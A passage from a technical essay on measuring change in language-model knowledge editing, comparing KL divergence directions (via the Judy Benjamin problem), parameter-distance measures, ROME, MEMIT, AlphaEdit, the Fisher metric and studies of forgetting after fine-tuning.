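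The two directions do agree about one common kind of new information. Suppose we divide the worlds into groups that do not overlap and learn a new probability for each group. Both directions then keep the proportions within each group and rescale only the totals, a rule known as *Jeffrey conditioning*. For example, if we learn that Ana lives in Rome with probability 0.99, Ben lives there with probability 0.743 by either measure. Eva and colleagues prove that a family of measures called f-divergences agrees on such cases. We have to treat complete certainty as a limit, because it gives some previously possible world probability zero, which makes the old-weighted divergence infinite for every candidate.

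The directions can differ when we learn a conditional probability. The best-known example is the Judy Benjamin problem, which Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy, a soldier, is lost in either friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory. Each territory contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

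Van Fraassen asked many audiences, and they overwhelmingly answered that Judy's probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 0.5. If she minimizes the new-weighted divergence, it rises to about 0.533. To see why, let r be her new probability of being in Red territory. The divergence is

r ln 2r + (1 − r) ln 2(1 − r) + 0.131 r

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at r = 1/2. The last term measures the change in the odds within Red territory from even to 3 to 1, and it is proportional to r. Judy can therefore reduce the total by shifting some probability to Blue. Under the old-weighted divergence, the corresponding term is proportional to Red's old probability, which she can't change, so she has no reason to shift any probability.

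Eva and colleagues give a general formula that yields different answers for four f-divergences:

| Measure | Probability of Blue territory |
|---|---|
| old-weighted KL | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| new-weighted KL | 0.533 |
| χ² divergence | 0.556 |

An edit such as "if Ana lives in Rome, Ben almost certainly does too" gives a model the same kind of information. The choice of measure determines whether the edit should also lower the model's probability that Ana lives in Rome.

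### Replies to the Judy Benjamin problem

The new-weighted answer looks strange because any odds except even ones make Blue more probable. In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) ask what Judy should do if she knows such a message is coming but not what the odds will be. It would be strange if she became more confident of being in Blue territory before hearing it.

The intuitive answer also has a problem, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose Judy is told that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. She seems to learn only that she is not in Red's Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. A rule that keeps this probability at 1/2 for every other message would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty.

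Grove and Halpern answer that Judy should condition after all, but on the fact that headquarters sent this message. They assume that she treats the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, that it would always have had the same form, and that she starts with a uniform distribution over the beliefs headquarters might hold. This gives the intuitive answer. They admit that "uniform" depends on how one describes those beliefs, so the choice of coordinates matters in this larger space too. For example, a distribution that is uniform over the probabilities of three of the areas is not uniform over their squares, or over the probability of Red together with the probabilities within each territory.

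They conclude that Judy has to consider where the message came from, and that there is probably no mechanical rule she could use instead. This answer is persuasive for Judy but less useful to an editor, because edits usually come without that kind of context.

Eva and colleagues want a single rule and argue for the old-weighted divergence, KL(P‖Q). Suppose we penalize a person's credences by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual world. Then, among the distributions that fit the new information, the one that minimizes KL(P‖Q) is the one she would expect to be most accurate, given her old beliefs. Under a broad class of reasonable accuracy scores, KL(P‖Q) is the only measure that both arises in this way and agrees with Jeffrey conditioning. They concede that someone who scores accuracy differently may not be convinced.

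In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case, though they suspect that no single rule suits every situation. Eva and colleagues note that Douven and Romeijn's solution is equivalent to minimizing the old-weighted divergence. By contrast, *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) gives an analysis that makes sense of the higher probability for Blue. According to Eva and colleagues, this analysis assumes that the informant left out nothing relevant.

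### Divergence in editing methods

In 2021, Nicola De Cao and colleagues trained a meta-learning editor with a limit on KL divergence, which kept the model's output probabilities from changing much on other inputs. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of editor a "learned editor". MEND (2022) used a similar penalty on divergence.

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used divergence as a score because tests that compare only the old and new answers can miss other changes. In their example, they used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium to place the Louvre in Rome. After the edit, mentioning the Louvre also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more probable.

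Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in January 2026 by varying λ, the penalty that MEMIT puts on disturbing other inputs. As they lowered λ from 1,500,000 to 150, the divergence on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts rose from 0.015 to 0.552, while the share of prompts on which the old answer remained more probable than the new one fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent. AlphaEdit and MEMIT also scored similarly on that share, at 87.2 and 87.7 percent, but their divergences were 0.63 and 0.43. This shows that divergence is more sensitive, though the test somewhat favours divergence because it uses the penalty's own measure of disturbance as the standard.

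For readers who find nats hard to interpret, Liu and colleagues also report what share of the model's most probable tokens stays the same. Huang and colleagues adopted both scores in June 2026. Other recent work measures the change differently:

- *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, uses absolute differences between the probabilities of chosen tokens. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 then counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. If each token competes with only one alternative, the old-weighted divergence is almost forty times larger for the first.
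- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes locality as keeping the original output distribution on unrelated prompts, but checks this through the probability of the original answer.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses divergence while making the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer without controlling what happens to the alternatives. KLOD stops raising it at a threshold, normally 0.85, and uses two penalties to limit other changes. The first applies at the positions where the model produces the new answer. It leaves out the required token, rescales the other tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, and keeps the resulting distribution close to what it was before the edit. The second limits changes to the model's predictions at earlier positions in the same text.

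The first penalty pushes the model towards Jeffrey conditioning on the next token. Suppose the model originally completes "Ana lives in" with "Paris" at probability 0.90, "Lyon" at 0.06 and "Rome" at 0.04. If the edit raises "Rome" to 0.85 and keeps the other two in the same proportion, "Paris" falls to about 0.14 and "Lyon" to about 0.01. By either direction of KL divergence, this is the smallest change that gives "Rome" a probability of 0.85. It is the smallest change only for this prompt, and does not determine what the model should answer about Ben.

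After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, KLOD preserved 44.75 percent of the model's earlier predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 1.87 percent for the same kind of fine-tuning with the usual objective. Both methods taught the model more than 99 percent of the new facts. KLOD did worse on paraphrases, with 47.4 percent correct compared with 55.8 percent. Raising the threshold to nearly 1 increased accuracy on paraphrases to 62.4 percent but reduced the share of predictions preserved to 19.5 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD did better on both paraphrases and preservation.

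Jeong and colleagues also tested what the penalties contribute. Without the penalty on alternative answers, preservation fell from 44.75 to 9.15 percent. In a version without the penalty on earlier positions, they compared two ways of protecting the answer positions. Leaving the required token out of the penalty preserved 41.3 percent of predictions, while including it preserved 32.9 percent, because it penalized the change the edit was supposed to make.

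The total divergence on an edited prompt can therefore be misleading. KLOD and a method called UltraEdit had almost the same total, 4.94 and 4.96. When Jeong and colleagues left out the required token, KLOD's divergence was 0.15 and UltraEdit's was 4.65. Nearly all of KLOD's change was to the new answer, whereas UltraEdit mostly shifted probability among the other tokens and taught the model only 36 percent of the new facts.

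Low divergence on unrelated prompts is not enough either, because the easiest way to achieve it is to change very little. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten editing methods, WISE had by far the lowest divergence on CounterFact, at 0.09, but the edited model gave the new answer in only 18 percent of cases. On zsRE, which uses different edits and different unrelated questions, WISE's divergence was 1.75, higher than that of six of the other nine methods.

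## Measuring change in the model's weights

Fact counts and output divergence both depend on the choice of prompts. *Parameter distance*, the size of the difference between the model's old and new weights, can be measured without prompts. But two networks with different weights can give identical answers to every prompt, and the smallest weight change that makes a given edit may have different side effects in each.

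### Four measures of an update

An update is the list of changes that an edit makes to the weights. Researchers measure or limit it in several ways:

- The *Euclidean norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The *largest single change* is the change in the weight that moved furthest.
- The *number of weights changed* counts them without regard to how far they moved.
- The *rank* applies to a matrix of weights. An update of rank one computes a single number from the matrix's input and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to its output. An update of rank two is a sum of two such updates, and so on.

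Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) used parameter distance in one of the earliest studies of editing, *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. They wanted to train a model on new facts without increasing its error on old ones, but checking the old facts during training would have taken a lot of computation. They limited the change in the weights instead, because a small enough change can affect the error only slightly. After each training step, they moved any weight that was more than δ from its original value back to a distance of δ. They also tried limiting the Euclidean norm of the change, but limiting each weight separately gave more stable results.

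One experiment changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters that fills in missing words, by training only its last layer. Before the edit, the model got 50.5 percent of the other facts right. With no limit on how much the weights could change, the edited model got 82.5 percent of the new facts right but only 1.1 percent of the others. With a limit, it got 77.8 percent of the new facts and 43.4 percent of the others right.

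The method still used a list of facts, because Zhu and colleagues chose the δ that gave the best average accuracy on new and old facts. The value matters a great deal, and only a test on facts shows that 0.004 is large. In another version of BERT-Base, raising δ from 0.001 to 0.004 increased accuracy on the new facts from 15.6 to 71.3 percent and reduced accuracy on the others from 27.8 to 17.7 percent.

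Later editing methods limit other features of the update. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions RECT, which makes the update sparse, and PRUNE, which reduces the largest factors by which the update can stretch an input. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes MPES, which penalizes any departure from the original weights.

### Three networks with the same answers

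Consider a network with three weights, a, b and c, and two outputs, ab and ac. Let the first output stand for Ana's city and the second for Ben's, with 1 meaning Paris and 2 meaning Rome. Both outputs start at 1, and an edit has to raise Ana's to 2. The table shows the smallest Euclidean change that does this from three different starting points:

| Weights before (a, b, c) | Weights after | Ana's output, ab | Ben's output, ac |
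|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | (10.00, 0.20, 0.1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 10, 10) | (0.20, 10.00, 10) | 2 | 2.00 |

The three networks compute the same function before the edit, but afterward Ben's output is still Paris in the second network, Rome in the third and somewhere in between in the first. The smallest change to the weights that doubles the product ab is to double whichever factor is small. Doubling b changes only Ana's output, but doubling a also doubles Ben's, because both outputs depend on a.

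We can turn any of the three networks into another by multiplying a by some number and dividing b and c by the same number. This change of coordinates can change which edit is smallest under the Euclidean norm, just as a change of vocabulary changed which revision was smallest under Dalal's rule.

The other measures don't single out one update. Starting from (1, 1, 1), a and b must both change by 0.41 to keep the largest single change as small as possible. The weight c can then move by up to 0.41 in either direction without raising that maximum, so Ben's output can be anything from 0.83 to 2. Counting changed weights gives the same tie in all three networks, between changing b alone, which keeps Ben in Paris, and changing a alone, which moves him. Rank is unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates, but both of these updates have rank one, so it can't distinguish them.

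*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) raised the same problem for a related measure. Researchers had suggested that a network generalizes better at a "flat" minimum, where its training error stays low when its weights change slightly. The paper shows that a careful choice of coordinates can make one minimum much flatter or sharper than others without changing the function the network computes. It concludes that the choice of coordinates and their geometry is arbitrary.

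### Rescaling a transformer

A transformer's weights can also change without changing its predictions. In the attention part of a layer, a query matrix and a key matrix turn the states of two tokens into vectors, and the product of these vectors determines how much information passes between the tokens. In the simplest case, described in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves this product and every prediction the same. The value and output matrices, which compute and write out the information passing between tokens, form another such pair.

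The basic design allows more changes than rescaling. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible matrix can transform the queries without changing the model's output if a matching matrix transforms the keys. Many recent models restrict this freedom because they mark a token's position by rotating its query and key. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that in these models, the only rotations that still preserve the output are those that rotate separate pairs of coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that simple rescaling still works. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the condition that query matrices sharing one key matrix must also share the transformation.

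Editors usually change a different part of the layer, the matrix that carries the neurons' values back to the residual stream. In models like Llama, each neuron's value is a product of two numbers, one of which depends linearly on its incoming "up" weights. We can therefore triple a neuron's up weights and divide its outgoing weights by three without changing the model's answers, but an editor who works on the outgoing weights then has a different matrix to change. Kim notes that this doesn't work for networks whose neurons use GELU, a function whose output doesn't scale in proportion to its input. GPT-2 and GPT-J both use GELU.

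### How ROME measures change

ROME avoids much of this problem by measuring how an update changes the layer's output instead of how far the weights move. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats the matrix W of outgoing weights as a memory. The neurons' activations at the last token of a subject's name form a *key* k, unrelated to the keys in attention. W maps k to a *value* v = Wk, which carries information about the subject.

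Let the columns of K be the keys already in use. The edit has to give Ana's key k a new value, so the update Δ must satisfy Δk = r, where r is the difference between the new value and the old one. ROME looks for the update that meets this condition and disturbs the other keys least. It assumes that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the stored keys and values. Under that assumption, the update adds exactly

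‖ΔK‖² = trace(Δ C Δᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

to the total squared error, so this is the quantity to minimize. The standard method for minimizing under a condition introduces an unknown vector Λ and requires

Δ C = Λ kᵀ, so that Δ = Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

It has rank one. It reads its input along the direction C⁻¹k, the edited key multiplied by the inverse of C, which is proportional to the keys' covariance around zero. The formula also shows what happens to any other key x, such as Ben's. Its value changes by r times the share

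(kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the share is 0, Ben's value stays the same, and if it is 1, his value changes by as much as Ana's.

Suppose that keys have only two coordinates, that Ana's is (1, 1) and that Ben's is (1, 0). In one collection of text, the average square of the first coordinate is 9 and that of the second is 1. In another collection, the two figures are swapped. In both, the coordinates vary independently around zero. The table gives Ben's share of Ana's change, before and after we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the matching weights by three:

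| Measure that the editor minimizes | Ben's share | Ben's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm of the update | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ROME's measure, first collection | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ROME's measure, second collection | 0.90 | 0.90 |

ROME's answer stays the same under the rescaling because C changes along with the keys. The same holds for any invertible linear change of the key coordinates. If every key k becomes Ak, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and the matrices A cancel out of the share. A linear change of the value coordinates also makes no difference, because it transforms r and the update in the same way. Eyre's formula for the misfit between a theory and the weather used an inverse covariance matrix for a similar reason.

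The answer now depends on the text used to compute C. In the first collection, many tokens have a large first coordinate, so a change there would disturb a lot. The update therefore mostly uses the second coordinate, which is zero in Ben's key, and the result for Ben changes little. In the second collection, a change to the first coordinate disturbs less, so the update mostly uses that one, and the result for Ben changes almost as much as the result for Ana. The ROME paper computes C from 100,000 keys in a sample of Wikipedia articles. It includes every token, not only names, so a key that occurs with "the" counts as much as one that occurs with "Ben". A sample of legal contracts or computer code would presumably give a different C.

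ROME also depends on the choice of layer. C describes how much one layer's output changes, not how much the model's answers change. The researchers edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because they found the strongest effects around that layer in their experiments, but they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. If that is right, the same edit has a smallest update for each of those layers, and ROME's measure provides no common scale for comparing them.

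One step in ROME, finding the new value, still depends on the value coordinates. It uses the training algorithm Adam, which treats each coordinate separately, and a mild penalty on size, measured as plain length.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of edits at once. Their editor, MEMIT, no longer requires each new value exactly. It minimizes the squared error on old and new keys together, which gives

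Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the keys of all the edited subjects, and R contains the changes required in their values. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by λ, the penalty on changing the outputs for other inputs, which is typically 15,000. With a single edit, the ratio between Ben's change and Ana's is the same as under ROME, so linear changes of the key and value coordinates don't affect it under MEMIT either.

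MEMIT spreads the change across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that smaller weight changes make editing more robust. MEMIT starts at the lowest of these layers and works upwards, dividing the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. This avoids picking a single layer, but dividing the change equally is also a choice, since one layer might make the change with far fewer side effects than another.

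*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prohibits changes to old facts instead of trading them off against new ones. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a matrix of keys to protect, the values of those keys cannot change. In practice, 100,000 keys from Wikipedia use almost every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore computes the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which show how strongly the keys use each direction, and protects only directions whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01. A projection matrix P removes these directions from the update. Among the remaining updates, AlphaEdit looks for one that fits the new facts and has a small Euclidean norm.

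The cutoff brings back the dependence on coordinates. In the example's first collection of text, the average squares are 9 and 1. With the cutoff set at 5 for illustration, AlphaEdit protects the first coordinate, makes the edit in the second, and leaves Ben's value unchanged. If we divide the first key coordinate by three and triple the second, with matching changes to the weights, the average squares become 1 and 9. AlphaEdit then protects the second coordinate and makes the edit in the first. Ben's key uses only the first coordinate, so his value now changes by as much as Ana's. ROME's share is 0.10 in both cases. A Llama model would give the same answers after this rescaling, so an editor could not tell from its behaviour which version to use.

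Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on geometry, put the two methods into one formula. For a single edit with key k, both produce the fraction E / (1 + E) of the requested change, where

- E = kᵀC₀⁻¹k for MEMIT
- E = kᵀPk / μ for AlphaEdit, with μ the strength of its norm penalty

MEMIT's E stays the same under any invertible linear change of the key coordinates. AlphaEdit's E is the squared length of the unprotected part of the key, so it depends on the units of those coordinates.

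AlphaEdit's projection P may matter less than its name, "null-space constraint", suggests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions of the edited layer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceed the cutoff, so P is almost the identity matrix. Switching off the projection hardly changed the scores over most of the range of norm penalties they tried, whereas raising the penalty from 0.00001 to 10 raised all the scores sharply. Lowering the cutoff so that P protected more directions improved the scores on unrelated facts but made edits fail more often. AlphaEdit's scores therefore appear to depend mostly on the plain Euclidean norm, the part of the method most sensitive to a change of coordinates.

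### The Fisher metric

A distance need not change with the coordinates if we convert the distance too. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the apparent dependence arises only when people transform the weights and forget the metric, the rule for measuring lengths, that they had been assuming. In the example with three weights, suppose we start at (1, 1, 1) with the Euclidean norm and then change coordinates to (10, 0.1, 0.1). The converted rule adds up

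(change in a / 10)² + (10 × change in b)² + (10 × change in c)²

and the smallest edit again leaves Ben's output at 1.41. The argument is correct, but it requires someone to decide that (1, 1, 1) was the right place to use the Euclidean norm. Rankings of worlds behaved in the same way under translation: they survived, provided that somebody had supplied one.

The *Fisher metric* provides a rule that doesn't favour any of the three networks, because it measures a step in the weights by its effect on the output probabilities. Let u be a small change in the weights, and let g be the gradient of the log probability of an output, which shows how that log probability responds to each weight. Then

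average KL divergence ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the average of ggᵀ over prompts and over the model's possible outputs. The quantity uᵀFu is the squared length of the step, so for small steps the divergence is half the squared length. It makes no difference at this scale which direction of KL divergence we use. A change of coordinates alters both u and F, but the length stays the same, since the outputs do. A step that only rescales a against b and c has length zero.

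But the average runs over prompts, so the prompt distribution is back. Suppose the three-weight network answers one prompt about Ben's city with ac and another about whether Ana and Ben share a city with the difference ab − ac, which is zero if they do. Treat each answer as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1, so that the divergence is half the squared change. If Ana's output rises slightly, Ben's should follow by a share s that minimizes

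w s² + (1 − w)(1 − s)²

where w is the weight on the prompt about Ben's city. The best share is 1 − w. With w = 0.8, Ben's output follows by a fifth of the change in all three networks, and with w = 0.2 by four fifths. Under the Euclidean norm, the share for a small step is one half, nearly zero or nearly one, depending on the network. The Fisher metric thus replaces a dependence on the weights' coordinates with a dependence on the questions.

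Zhu and colleagues had already derived this metric in 2020, by showing that their limit on old facts reduces to it when few facts change and the weights barely move. They tried an approximation computed from batches of 128 examples, but it worked no better than the simple limit on individual weights. This may be because gradients with opposite signs cancelled, which would have happened if they averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them.

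Yang and colleagues processed each example separately, using 1,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The full matrix F is far too large for a language model, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, so they kept only its diagonal:

penalty = Σ Fᵢ × (change in weight i)²

This version still gives the same result when weights are rescaled, since multiplying a weight by ten divides its Fᵢ by a hundred. It no longer gives the same result under rotation, and its smallest change can differ from the full metric's. In the three-weight network, suppose the prompts for the two cities count equally and the prompt about sharing a city doesn't count. The smallest change under the full metric then leaves Ben's output unchanged. Under the diagonal version, it raises Ben's output by a third of the change in Ana's, because the diagonal version omits the way a change in c could offset a change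 in a.

On CounterFact, FisherEdit's average score was higher than AlphaEdit's on all three models tested:

| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 82.7 | 84.1 |

The gains are modest, given that FisherEdit replaces a crude measure with a principled one. It estimates F from school and professional exam questions, while the benchmark's questions are about people and places, so a different set of questions might have produced larger gains. It also estimates F only once, before the first edit, although the approximation holds only near the original weights.

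*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses a closely related matrix to find directions in which the weights can move with little effect on a chosen set of abilities. It proves that AlphaEdit's exact prohibition is stricter than necessary. An update that leaves a layer's output unchanged for every protected input cannot affect the answers, but some updates that change the output also leave the answers unchanged, because later layers don't respond to the difference. This does not contradict the finding that AlphaEdit's projection removes very little, because the proof concerns complete protection of the chosen inputs, whereas AlphaEdit's cutoff blocks only the most heavily used directions.

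CrispEdit kept the average loss of ability below 1 percent, but it also uses a cutoff, and it has to rank directions from sharp to flat before applying it. Directions that have no effect still have none after a change of coordinates. Other directions count as flat if the error rises little for each unit of Euclidean distance, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* showed that a change of coordinates can easily alter how much it rises.

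### The coordinates that training used

Parameter distance still has practical advantages. An editor can compute it by subtraction, without running the model or collecting facts, sample text or exam questions. It also covers abilities that nobody thought to test, since they all depend on the weights. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that the weights grow rapidly as repeated edits with MEMIT begin to fail, which is some support for tracking parameter distance.

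There is also reason to think that a trained model's coordinates are not arbitrary. The three small networks compute the same function but would learn differently. Kim shows this with the product ab. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. The products starting from (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equal before the step and differ by 8.1 times the learning rate after it. Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps two rescaled copies of a model equivalent if both use the same learning rate.

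The effect is large enough to matter in practice. Kim took a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaled its paired matrices and resumed training. The rescaling barely changed the model's error at first, but by the end of training its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than the original's. Choosing other coordinates for the same function therefore changes how a model learns, whereas saying "minnesotan" instead of "rainy" doesn't change how anyone learns.

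*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) finds that rotating the queries and keys together affects neither the model's answers nor how gradient descent with momentum trains it. Such rotations also leave the Euclidean norm unchanged, so it is a fairly good measure of change for this optimizer. Rotation does affect training with Adam, which is why Adam produced the favoured axes in the residual stream. Adam's first step moves all weights equally far, so the largest change to any single weight may be a better measure for it than the Euclidean norm.

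An editor who distrusts the scale of a particular checkpoint could choose one by convention. Kim proves that each pair of matrices has exactly one rescaled version in which both have the same Euclidean norm, and that all rescaled copies of the pair share this version. If we balance a against b and c in this way before editing, all three small networks become (1.19, 0.84, 0.84), and the smallest Euclidean change leaves Ben's output at 1.31. This convention gives a unique answer, but so would rescaling to make a equal to b, which would leave Ben's output at 1.41.

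The smallest Euclidean change approximates how the model would generalize from the new fact if it learned that fact through ordinary training. If an editor continued training on Ana's new address with small steps of gradient descent, Ben's output would end at about 1.41, 1.00 or 2.00, the same values as in the table. Generalizing this way could give a sensible guess about Ben if the model had learned from many families who moved together. But the network that starts at (0.1, 10, 10) does so because somebody rescaled a file, so its output that Ben moved to Rome has no such basis.

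## Where the measures disagree in practice

Several studies apply two or more measures of change to the same models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared weight change, change in internal activity and output divergence to see which best predicts how much a model forgets. They trained models on new tasks instead of editing single facts.

### Predicting what a model forgets

The study was meant to explain why supervised fine-tuning made models lose more of their earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did, even though both can bring a model to the same score on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

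To compare the measures over hundreds of runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classifies images. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on the digits alone, and checked how much worse it had become at recognizing clothing. The digit task was only to tell odd from even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could get a perfect score in many different ways. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

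| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Old-weighted KL divergence | 0.96 |
| New-weighted KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm (the most the update can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Internal activity, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
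| Internal activity, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

The divergences were computed on the digits, the new task, yet the old-weighted one predicted the loss on clothing, the old task, almost perfectly. The Fisher-weighted distance did much worse, although it used clothing images. For small steps it should approximate the divergence on those images, so probably either the steps were too large or this version of the metric was too crude.

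Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which answers to the digit task would be perfectly accurate while staying closest to the original network in KL divergence, and used those answers for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

The fit was weaker in language models. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities. Divergence on the new task gave an R² of 0.71. They report no R² for weights or internal activity in the language models, so the ranking of the measures is based only on the image classifier.

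They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the original distribution conditioned on success, which has the smallest new-weighted divergence from the original of any always-correct distribution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that the theory uses the new-weighted direction, while experiments on forgetting often use the old-weighted one. For the image classifier, the choice of direction made little difference.

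### Other models and other tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser connection. Across their models, training methods and tasks, the correlation between old-weighted divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation. They tried supervised fine-tuning both on a model's own correct answers and on answers from a larger model. The table gives the divergence for two small models and the loss on other tasks, in percentage points:

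| Model and new task | Divergence, own answers | Divergence, larger model's answers | Loss, own answers | Loss, larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 | 61.1 | 6.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 | 1,254.7 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 | 47.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
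| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 | 846.6 | 19.5 | 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the training that moved the model further caused the smaller loss. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every case.

Comparisons between tasks can be more misleading still. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. After fine-tuning on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, it had a divergence of 3.0 but lost 14 points. A fixed divergence limit of 10 would have rejected the first model and accepted the second.

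Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the connection in a setting closer to editing. They trained models on either 5,000 invented news passages that changed facts about particular people and things, or biomedical documents, and correlated the divergence on the training material with the loss of skill in mathematics and in following instructions. All four correlations were positive for the news passages, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents, the lowest at −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six models, so the individual figures are uncertain, but none is close to the near-perfect fit for the image classifier.

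The paper's training method also uses KL divergence, but with a different starting point. It trains the model to predict a sentence from a document as the original model would after reading the sentences before it. On the news passages, a Qwen 7B model trained this way answered 44.2 percent of questions about the new facts correctly and scored 77.7 on following instructions, compared with 40.9 and 65.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Measuring from the original model counts any new answer about Ben as a change, while measuring from the original model after it has read the news about Ana counts Ben's move as a change only if that model would not have inferred it.

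In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of distance between models' outputs, failed to reflect how much of its earlier performance a model kept. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was 0.01093 away from the original and kept 82.6 percent of its earlier performance. After training on its own outputs with a teacher model's guidance, it was 0.01092 away but kept 95.2 percent.

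### Why the choice of prompts matters

Mathematics guarantees a connection between divergence and forgetting only when researchers measure both on the same prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for any test scored from 0 to 1,

change in average score ≤ average of √(2 × KL divergence)

where both averages run over the test's own prompts. If the divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, the average score can't move by more than 20 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for the prompts of an earlier task. It adds that limiting divergence on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

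In the example of Ana and Ben, no measurement on the prompt about Ana's city could have shown which of the two edited models had changed Ben's city. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a large model has too many earlier tasks to check, and they acknowledge that they don't know why this divergence predicts forgetting on other tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the same formula but averages over tasks that the model should retain, which somebody has to choose.

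The choice of tests also determines how much a model appears to forget. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 7B on the news passages, its scores fell by an average of 1.7 points on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but by an average of 16.5 points on tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. They found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills the model had acquired late in its training.

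Even for one ability, the size of a change can depend on whether researchers measure the model's outputs or its internal representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that training on narrow data quickly suppresses other abilities in a model's outputs, while the internal representations that support them drift much more slowly. Soon after such training, a benchmark may show that an ability is gone, while an internal measure may show that most of what supports it remains. The benchmark matters more to someone about to use the model, but the internal measure may matter more to someone who wants to restore the ability.

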